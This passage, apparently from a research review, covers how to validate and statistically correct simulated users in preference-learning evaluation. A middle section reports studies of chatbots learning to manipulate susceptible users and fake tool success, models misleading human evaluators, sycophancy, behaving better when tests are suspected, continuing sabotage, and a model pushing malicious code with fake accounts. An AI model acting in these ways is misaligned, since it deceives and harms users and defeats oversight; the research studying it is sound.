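| Werker-Brenner | Calibrate, then validate | Use data to limit the possible settings, then keep the versions whose output fits the evidence best |
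| History-friendly | Calibrate, then validate | Build the model from the detailed history of one industry, such as computers, and try to reproduce that history |

The history-friendly approach makes the most of rich evidence, but a model that reproduces the one history it was built from may fail on all others. The other two approaches accept that several versions of a model may fit the evidence. In a footnote, Windrum and colleagues pass on a reviewer's suggestion that the modeller does not need to know which of these versions is right if they all give the same answer to the policy question.

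This suits comparisons of preference learning methods well. A researcher could first use a modest set of human choices to discard the simulated raters that do not fit them, then test every method with each remaining rater, as Knox and colleagues tested every method with both of their teachers. If the best method still depends on the rater, the researcher can look for a question that the remaining raters would answer differently and put it to real people.

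Sometimes no version of a model fits the data. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) addresses whether a poor fit comes from bad settings or from the model's design. It looks at how well a model can fit the data across all its permitted settings, then checks whether a new design fits better. Someone who has rewritten a persona prompt twenty times without bringing the simulated choices closer to real people's faces the same question, and may need a different kind of simulator.

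### People change when the policy changes

A model can pass all these tests and still fail once somebody acts on its predictions. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to behaviour under one policy may not predict behaviour under another, because people respond to the change. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when people came to expect the inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and the relationship broke down.

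Lucas wanted economists to model the goals and constraints that stay the same when policy changes. *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation* argues that the standard models of this kind leave out interaction because they assume a single representative person, and it favours agent-based models for policy experiments. But Lucas's critique also applies to agents with fixed rules. If a modeller estimated the rules under the old policy, the agents will keep following them under the new one.

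A preference learner is a policy in this sense, because it changes what its users see and therefore what they do. Suppose a reader of a news app opens 60% of football stories and 40% of political ones. A focused method shows only football, while a mixed method shows equal numbers of both. A simulated reader whose habits never change opens 60% of the focused method's stories and 50% of the mixed method's. A real reader shown only football might tire of it and open only 45% of the stories, and then the mixed method would be better.

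The problem is harder if the reader instead grows fonder of football, because a ground-truth reward written in advance would no longer describe what the reader wants. The researcher would have to decide whether to judge the app by the reader's old taste or the new one, and a more realistic simulation cannot settle that.

Carroll and colleagues encountered a version of the Lucas critique in Overcooked, where people learned to work around a bad partner and the simulated human could not. The right check is to calibrate a simulator under one policy and validate it under another. The ConvApparel experiment, with its good and bad shopping assistants, comes close to this. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2026) recommends validating a simulation by how realistic it is in the setting where its parts were fitted. That is a sensible minimum, but a simulator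 can meet it and still mispredict how people would respond to a new assistant.

Preference-learning researchers have an advantage over economists, who have only one history to compare their models with. A laboratory can give real people a new assistant and see what they do.

### What 35 generative simulations left out

Language models have revived agent-based modelling because they let researchers give each agent a persona, a memory and the ability to converse. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which such agents interacted and were meant to reproduce human social behaviour. They found the studies mainly through a search in March 2025. Twenty-two studies relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 of those used nothing else. Typically, researchers, crowdworkers or another language model judged whether the agents were believable, or the researchers noted a resemblance to a known pattern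 such as echo chambers. About half of the 35 studies objectively compared some of their results with outside evidence.

Even objective checks often measured something other than what the study was about. Some studies simulated social media to learn how a platform's algorithms affect its users, but measured whether the posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg would prefer to check when users share posts or form connections.

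One of the reviewed studies tested whether an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment influences later reactions. The agents followed the herd, as people do, but more strongly. Comparing them with people revealed this difference, which someone judging only whether the agents were believable would probably have missed.

Although the same model can give different results each time, most of the studies ran their simulation only once, partly because of cost. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, one run would cost $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one. Trying every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the better one. (The review gives the last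 figure as $500,000, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Most tests of preference learning need far fewer calls, so cost is less of a reason to run them only once.

One person classified all 35 studies, and many were preprints from an early stage of the field, so the exact counts matter less than the general picture. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that researchers often fail to check whether their agents vary enough for the research question.

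Too little variety can change the whole outcome when individuals influence one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the example of 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else to start, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. If all 100 people instead had a threshold of 50, roughly the average, nobody would start. A simulation could therefore get the average person right and still fail to predict the riot.

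### Language models against hand-written rules

Supporters of language-model agents can reply that the older models were no better validated. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that modellers often assumed whatever rules made sense to them, and rarely allowed for memories, beliefs or stories. A language-model agent can draw on all of these, and it can react to a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. If a shop starts charging $5 for returns, a scripted shopper changes its behaviour only if somebody programmed a response, while a language-model shopper may reconsider the purchase. This is a real advantage given the Lucas critique. But the agent may not reconsider as people would, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike their training data.

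Supporters can also point to successful predictions, such as those Hewitt and colleagues made for unpublished experiments. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) accepts that simulations can predict well but distinguishes prediction from substitution. A simulation only has to match what people do to predict their behaviour, but to replace human subjects it would also have to capture the process behind that behaviour. Matching results cannot establish that it does, because different processes can produce the same results (equifinality). Prediction is often enough for ranking preference learning methods, as long as the new methods resemble those on which the predictions have already proved accurate.

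A compromise is to use language models for only some of the behaviour. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of organisations in the AI industry, language models make strategic decisions such as how to allocate investment, while fixed rules govern the market and the scoring. This division makes it easier to trace a surprising result to its source. The paper draws conclusions about patterns rather than exact numbers.

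### Validation standards in 2026

There is still no agreed standard for validating simulated people. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes current evaluation as sparse and inconsistent, and calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible methods.

*VISA* (2026), a format for describing agent-based models, is more specific. It asks modellers to list what they validated at three levels: individual behaviour, mechanisms and overall output. Each entry names the evidence for comparison, the statistical test and the condition for passing. For a simulated rater, the entries might look like this (the thresholds are only illustrations):

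| Level | Comparison with people | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How often a rater repeats a choice on the same pair | Within 5 points of the human rate |
| Mechanism | How much a longer answer raises the chance of winning | Within the human 95% confidence interval |
| Overall output | Order of the competing methods | Same order wherever the human difference is clear |

A modeller could still choose easy tests, but readers would see at once if a level had none.

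*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also describes a two-stage procedure from 2025, in which agents first replicate established experiments and then generate new predictions. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises researchers who reproduce some human results and then argue that language models could stand in for people more broadly in the same field. The same objection applies to this procedure unless somebody tests the new predictions on people.

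## Harmful behaviour found with simulated users

Modellers have proposed validation standards that mostly concern how well simulated people predict real ones. Safety researchers can often use simulations that fall short of these standards, because one plausible simulated user is enough to show that a training method can produce a harmful assistant. Finding no harm is much weaker evidence that the method is safe, because the simulation may leave out the people whom the assistant would harm.

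If an assistant manipulates only the 2% of its users who are easiest to manipulate, a random sample of 50 real users has a 36% chance of including none of them. If every simulated user is sensible and independent, even a million simulated conversations would not reveal the manipulation.

### Training that targeted susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could happen if companies trained chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. In one of four settings, the chatbot was a therapist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 77,000 user profiles, each with an opening message and a problem such as gambling or overspending. The chatbot replied, and another language model rated the reply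 from 1 to 10 as the user would.

The rating model's instructions depended on the user. For a susceptible user with a spending problem, it was told that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of the overspending, and for the others, that the user wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The chatbot could read a susceptible user's profile, which hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

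The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

When every user was susceptible, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, drug use and theft. When only 2% were susceptible, it learned to encourage such behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

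The safeguards the team tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to manipulate 2% of its users.

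### What the simulation assumed

The researchers told some simulated users to reward harmful advice, but this did not guarantee that training would produce it. The chatbot's safety training might have prevented it, and nobody instructed the chatbot to treat users differently. The experiment supports the claim that if some users reward harmful advice and the chatbot can recognise them, this kind of training can teach it to target them. Only evidence about real people can show whether some of them do reward harmful advice and whether a chatbot can recognise them.

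Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that harmful behaviour can emerge, and did not try to estimate how common it would be. They acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. In their action-advice setting, which is also unrealistic, users who decide to do something harmful enjoy it and then give the chatbot higher ratings. They did not experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

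The rarer susceptible users are, the more reliably a chatbot must recognise them to gain from targeting them. Suppose encouraging gambling raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A chatbot that cannot tell users apart raises its average rating by encouraging them all only if more than half are susceptible, while one that recognises susceptible users perfectly gains however few there are. Now suppose the chatbot relies on a pleading tone, which appears in 90% of susceptible users' messages and 5% of everyone else's. If 2% of users are susceptible, only 27% of those with a pleading tone are susceptible, so encouraging everyone with that tone would lower the average rating.

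The cue in the 2% experiment was about as clear as possible. The team also tried other cues, but in a population where half the users were susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit this even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was susceptible from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A cue that unreliable might not be enough if only 2% of users were susceptible. The 2% experiment therefore shows that targeting is possible, but not that a chatbot would learn to target such a small group among real users, who aren't labelled as susceptible or not.

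### Real evaluators before and after training

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. But they also cite evidence that training can teach models to mislead annotators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured real evaluators' errors before and after preference training.

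In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers trained two models for the reading task, one with a reward model built for that task and one with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.

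| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training (%) | Error rate after training (%) | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 9.4 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 14.3 |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The models had learned to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

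The programming reward was a very crude, scripted synthetic human, and the model that learned to satisfy it also misled real people. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The rule's results correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another.

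The evidence from the reading task is weaker. A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, points out that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The model being trained could therefore learn to give convincing answers but seldom correct ones. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated therapy users, advised the critics.

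The critics repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain all of the original result. They tested only one setup and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault.

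The evaluators' errors were real, so these models did mislead people. The critics question whether ordinary preference training would produce such models. Using real evaluators does not make an experiment realistic if the models were trained in an unrealistic way. The critics still accept the general danger, and note that it has already appeared in commercial products trained on users' own feedback.

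In PRISM-X, a more recent study, both the training data and the final ratings came from real people. Kirk and colleagues found that training on participants' preferences made the assistants more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and that people rewarded both traits. This behaviour is much milder than encouraging a gambler, but it is similar in kind, and the finding needs no assumption about what people reward. The experiment took each person 52 minutes on average, so it cannot show whether people come to rely on such an assistant or make worse decisions because of it.

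### How often an assistant gives in

Researchers also use simulated users to measure how common sycophancy is. Typically the simulated user disputes the assistant's answer, and researchers count how often the assistant gives in. This rate depends on when the simulated user objects.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Huang took conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message. The table shows how often the replies disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position.

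| Who replied | After a challenge (%) | After an endorsement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Real users objected much more often when the assistant disagreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna, simulating a user, objected equally often whether it agreed or disagreed. Luna's objections depended more on whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

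Simulated users can make a sycophantic assistant look more sensible than it is. When the assistant challenged them, real users objected 19.3% of the time if the assistant was right and 23.8% if it was wrong. With Luna simulating the user, the figures were 21.1% and 48.8%. Suppose an assistant is right in half of its challenges and gives in whenever the user objects. With real users, it would have been right in 45% of the cases where it gave in, compared with 30% with Luna.

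No single correction would work for all the simulators. Claude Opus 5.5 was at least as sensitive to disagreement as real users but objected more than twice as often, though these figures come from only 200 conversations. Huang also used a language model to decide which replies were objections, and with one of two alternative judges, the difference between Luna and real users almost disappeared.

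Even limiting the simulated customer's politeness changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 τ-bench tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study, though some probably changed by chance. Developers should therefore be wary of quoting a failure rate from a single simulated user.

### Models that suspect a test

A capable model may detect that a user is simulated, since simulated users tend to write long, polite and flawless messages. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, good behaviour with simulated users is weak evidence that it treats real users well.

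The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a separate measure for this in Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of conversations,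 compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

One way to estimate the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without the added line.

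Tests that start partway through a task can reveal sabotage that ordinary tests miss. AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. But when it had models continue work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time. AISI also says such findings are limited because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

Models can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as simulated. In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer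 into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing that the people were simulated may therefore not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous outside tests too.

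Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models detected that they were in a test.

More realistic simulated users might help answer such questions, but nobody seems to have measured whether they make models less suspicious. A researcher could give a model the same requests as written by real users, a fine-tuned simulator and a role-playing simulator, then compare how often it suspects it is being tested and how often it misbehaves. Both measurements matter because a model could become less suspicious without behaving differently. Realistic users would not help if something else gave the test away, such as a company with no trace outside the prompt or an implausibly easy chance to cheat.

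## Calculating what a simulated result is worth

One alarming simulation result can be reason enough to investigate a training method. But before adopting a method because it did well in simulation, a developer needs to know how much that success should count, which can be partly worked out with simple arithmetic.

### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of a simulated success is

(chance of the success if the method helps people) / (chance of the success if it does not)

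Multiplying the odds that the method helps by this number gives the new odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical simulators, with starting odds of 1 to 1.

| | Lenient simulator | Strict simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the method helps | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success if it does not | 0.6 | 0.1 |
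| Bayes factor of a success | 1.5 | 9 |
| Probability that the method helps, after a success | 60% | 90% |
| Probability that the method helps, after a failure | 20% | 10% |

Both simulators pass nine out of ten methods that help, so testing them only on successful methods could not reveal the difference between them. The lenient simulator is still useful for discarding methods, because a failure lowers the probability that a method helps from 50% to 20%.

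The starting probability matters too. If only one new idea in ten helps people, a success raises the probability that an idea helps from 10% to 14% with the lenient simulator and to 50% with the strict one.

Researchers rarely report how often a simulation succeeds when the real effect is absent. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) did so in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, in an expanded version of their psychology replications with 156 experiments and three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original study had found no effect. Dividing the first range by the second gives a Bayes factor between 0.9 and 1.2, so a significant simulated result was almost worthless as evidence of a real effect.

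That is probably too harsh. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects, and the false alarms presumably include results in either direction. If half of them went against the researcher's prediction, a significant result in the predicted direction would have a Bayes factor of about 2. Significance is also a poor definition of success, because with enough simulated participants almost any difference becomes significant. It would be better to require a minimum effect size, such as a win rate of 55%.

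A laboratory can estimate its own Bayes factor from past methods, but it needs many that it has tested on both simulated and real people. If one out of ten unhelpful methods succeeded in simulation, their true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 45%. At 45%, the strict simulator's Bayes factor would be 2 instead of 9.

Trying several prompts and reporting the best also weakens the evidence. Suppose each of five prompts gives an unhelpful method a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A helpful method is almost certain to succeed at least once, so the Bayes factor falls from 9 to about 2.4.

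### Simulators that share mistakes

If two simulators each have a Bayes factor of 9 and their errors are unrelated, a success with both has a Bayes factor of 81, which raises a 50% probability to about 99%. If the second simulator is a copy of the first, the factor stays at 9.

Most pairs of language models are somewhere in between. The value of a second success depends on how likely it is after the first. Suppose both models rate long answers highly, and an unhelpful method passes the first test by writing at length. It might then pass the second test 80% of the time, while a helpful method that has passed the first might pass the second 95% of the time. The second success has a Bayes factor of only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and raises the probability that the method is helpful from 90% to 91%.

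Using models from different companies does not solve this. Cui and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that simulated effects were consistently larger than human ones, by a factor of about two to three. Anyone who treated the three models' results as independent evidence of a large effect would have been overconfident. A second simulator adds more evidence if it is likely to fail differently, for example because its developers trained it on real users' messages. Disagreement between simulators shows that the result depends on which one is used.

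### How few systems lie behind a high rank correlation

A high rank correlation can rest on very little data. For n systems, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6D / (n³ − n)

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each system's two ranks. If the simulation swaps two neighbours and gets everything else right, D is 2. The table shows how often a random order would do at least that well.

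| Systems | Correlation with one swap of neighbours | Chance of the exact order | Chance of the exact order or one such swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 in 6 | 3 in 6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 in 24 | 4 in 24 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1 in 720 | 6 in 720 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 in 3.6 million | 10 in 3.6 million |

AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.94 is based on six systems. A random ranking would match or beat it less than 1% of the time, so the simulation clearly contained some information about people. PRISM-X had only four assistants. One of its simulations reproduced the exact human order, but a random ranking would do so one time in 24.

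Beating chance is a low standard, because some pairs of systems are easy to order. Given the standard errors that Dubois and colleagues report, two human win rates have to differ by almost 5 points before the gap is clear. Of the 15 pairs that the six systems form, 11 differ by at least that much, and the simulation ordered all 11 correctly. It also matched the human order in three of the other four, but the human order of those four is uncertain. The result is therefore good evidence that the simulation can separate methods at least 5 points apart, but it provides little evidence about closer ones.

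Adding systems that are easy to rank raises the correlation without improving the simulator. Suppose a simulator puts two similar methods in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of −1. If the researcher adds one excellent system and one terrible one, and the simulator places both correctly, the correlation rises to 0.8. With eight added systems, all placed correctly, it would be 0.99. A new method usually competes with a close rival, and the higher correlation doesn't show whether the simulator can put those two in the right order.

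A better test would use many pairs of similar methods. If a simulator picks the better method in three-quarters of such pairs, its verdict on a new pair has a Bayes factor of 3. But 15 correct answers out of 20 would leave the true rate anywhere between 51% and 91%, and finding out which method people prefer takes many comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate that is d away from one half, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

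(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

independent comparisons. That is 784 for a true win rate of 55% and 4,900 for 52%. Twenty pairs that differ by 5 points would take about 15,700 comparisons, so laboratories would probably have to pool their results.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Statistical calibration uses human answers to correct simulated ones, and skipping it can produce misleading results even when the model is accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a regression used labels that were 90% accurate as if people had provided them. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

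Prediction-powered inference is one way of making the correction. The researcher collects human answers on some items, and simulated answers on those items and many others of the same kind. Then

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average on the human items − simulated average on the other items)

Suppose 100 people each compare a new assistant with the old one on a different request, and 54 prefer the new one. The simulator picks the new assistant on 66 of the same requests, but on 62% of 10,000 others, so the 100 requests seem to have suited the new assistant slightly better than usual. With λ at 0.5, the corrected win rate is 54 − 0.5 × (66 − 62), or 52%. The simulator overstates the new assistant's win rate by about 12 points, but this doesn't bias the corrected rate, because the same error is in both simulated averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

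The weight λ sets how much to rely on the simulator. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, s that of the simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between the two on the same items. With n people and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the corrected average is

(σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n

This variance is smallest when λ = ρσ/s, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. With people alone, it would be σ²/n. Adding the simulation therefore makes n people as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) people alone, a number called the effective sample size. Statisticians have long used the same idea, called control variates, in other simulations.

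| Correlation ρ | What 100 people are worth with the best λ | What 100 people are worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

The last column assumes that human and simulated answers vary equally. With a weak simulator and a weight of 1, the correction adds more noise than it removes, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation.

This table uses the correlation between individual answers, so AlpacaFarm's 0.94, which is a correlation between systems, should not be used here. A more relevant figure is the 0.20 correlation between the answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins and those of the people they imitated. In a study of the same kind, using those twins would be equivalent to adding about four human participants for every hundred.

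Human inconsistency limits the gain, however good the simulator is. If people's answers correlate at 0.6 with their own answers on another occasion, and the differences are random, no prediction can correlate with a single answer at more than 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Adding a simulator to a study of 100 people can then make it worth at most a study of 250 people.

The formula also depends on several conditions:

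- The human items are a random sample of the items that matter, or the researcher knows how to reweight them. A correction based on students does not apply to pensioners.
- Nobody used the human answers to train the simulator or choose its prompt.
- The human answers are independent. Ten answers from one person count for less than one answer each from ten people.
- There are many more simulated answers than human ones. At ρ = 0.5, 100 people are worth 114 with 100 extra simulated answers and 129 with 1,000.
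- The sample is large enough to estimate λ. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found that choosing λ from very few human labels makes the confidence intervals too narrow. They suggest fixing it at 1 or choosing it from separate data.

### Choosing the mix of people and simulations

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) builds whole studies around this correction. It treats human responses as the standard and language-model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. Its power analysis helps a researcher choose how many of each to pay for.

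The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Another team applied the method to two large surveys, with 100 human responses, and raised the effective sample size by up to 14%. Both results correspond to a ρ of about 0.35.

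Prices affect the best mix. Suppose a human answer costs $1 and a simulated one costs 1 cent, and the researcher has $1,000. People alone would provide 1,000 answers. Allowing for the cost of the simulated answers, the best mix would be:

| Correlation ρ | Simulated answers per human answer | Effective sample size for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1,190 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 3,620 |

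At ρ = 0.2, even simulated answers at a hundredth of the price of human ones bring no noticeable gain. Hullman and colleagues also question whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to correct a simulation still needs it. At the correlations found so far, the simulation will often be unnecessary unless each human answer is expensive.

### How many respondents a model is worth

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the question under study. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) covers the case where nobody has put that question to people yet, but human answers to similar questions are available.

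In one analogy, the model is a call centre with a fixed number of people, drawn at random from the population. Each query goes to one of them. A researcher who sends a million queries learns exactly what those few people think, but nothing more about everybody else.

To estimate the number, Huang and colleagues take old questions with known human answers and calculate a confidence interval for each from k simulated responses. When k is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the human average. As k grows, they narrow around the model's own average and start to miss the human one. Huang and colleagues choose the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average often enough. They also widen every interval by a fixed factor, and divide k by that factor to get the number of people.

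They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were worth about as much as those of 58 people. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, no model's answers were worth more than those of about 20 people. A random sample of 58 people measures an evenly split opinion to within about 13 percentage points, and a sample of 20 to within about 22.

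These figures describe particular models and prompts, and results from newer models may be worth more. The figures also apply only to new questions that resemble the ones already tested. A comparison of two assistants could be more accurate than the figures suggest if the simulator's errors are the same for both, but that needs checking too. Either way, the tiny margin of error from asking 100,000 simulated raters is misleading.

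### Audits and judges in 2026

Emmenegger and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to test whether chatbots answer election questions differently when users mention their race or party, for example by writing "I am a Democrat." They compared answers from three chatbots in 72 combinations of chatbot and user description, with 186 questions in each. GPT-5 mini rated how similar every pair of answers was in meaning. People rated only 40 pairs per combination, but with five ratings per pair, this still required 5,760 participants.

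Forty pairs are too few to learn much about GPT-5 mini's errors, so the researchers also used the other 71 combinations. They fitted a curve to these that converts the model's ratings into human ones, then corrected the result with the 40 pairs from the combination itself, which narrowed the confidence intervals. They also proved that once λ is at its best value, only a nonlinear curve can help. Adding a constant to the ratings or rescaling them leaves ρ unchanged, and the precision depends only on ρ.

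The researchers did not have human ratings for all the pairs, so they could not check how often these intervals contained the true human average. They tested this separately, using GPT-5 mini in place of the humans and GPT-4o mini in place of the model. Part of the evidence that the intervals are reliable at this sample size therefore comes from synthetic humans, although the underlying theory does not depend on them.

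*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) covers evaluations in which a language model rates every item and people rate a sample, which is used to correct the model's ratings. Because the researcher decides which items people rate, the correction stays valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly. The paper shows how to choose the number of items and the number of human ratings for a given chance of detecting an effect, and recommends more human ratings where the model predicts them poorly.

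Suppose half of an evaluation is maths, where ρ is 0.9, and half is writing, where ρ is 0.3. It is best to divide the human ratings between the halves in proportion to √(1 − ρ²), which puts 69% of them in writing. One hundred ratings are then worth 207, compared with 182 if the researcher divides them equally.

### A worked study plan

Suppose a team has eight new methods for training a writing assistant and wants to know whether any of them beats its current method. It would adopt a new method if real users preferred its output to the current method's in at least 55% of comparisons. The numbers below are illustrative.

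| Stage | What the team compares with the current assistant | Judges | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | All eight methods | Two different simulators | 2,000 per method and simulator |
| Pilot | The two best methods and one rejected method | People | 100 per method |
| Main study | The better finalist | New people, with simulated answers as a correction | 700 human, 7,700 simulated |

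In the first stage, the team sets the rule for success before seeing any results and uses simulators that did not supply the training reward. Two thousand comparisons give a standard error of about 1 percentage point. More comparisons would add little, because the simulators' biases are probably larger than that. As a baseline, the team also ranks the methods with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

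If the final assistant will learn from human preferences, the team should retrain the finalists on human labels before the pilot and search again for the best settings, as Dubois and colleagues had to. The pilot then uses 300 people, each of whom makes one comparison on a request of their own. It compares the two finalists and one rejected method with the current assistant, using 100 comparisons for each. If the finalists' win rates differ by 5 points, the pilot would identify the better one about 76% of the time. The team picks the rejected method at random to check the screening. If that method wins 60 or more of its comparisons, the team should test the other rejected methods on people too, because a method no better than the current assistant would win that many only 3% of the time.

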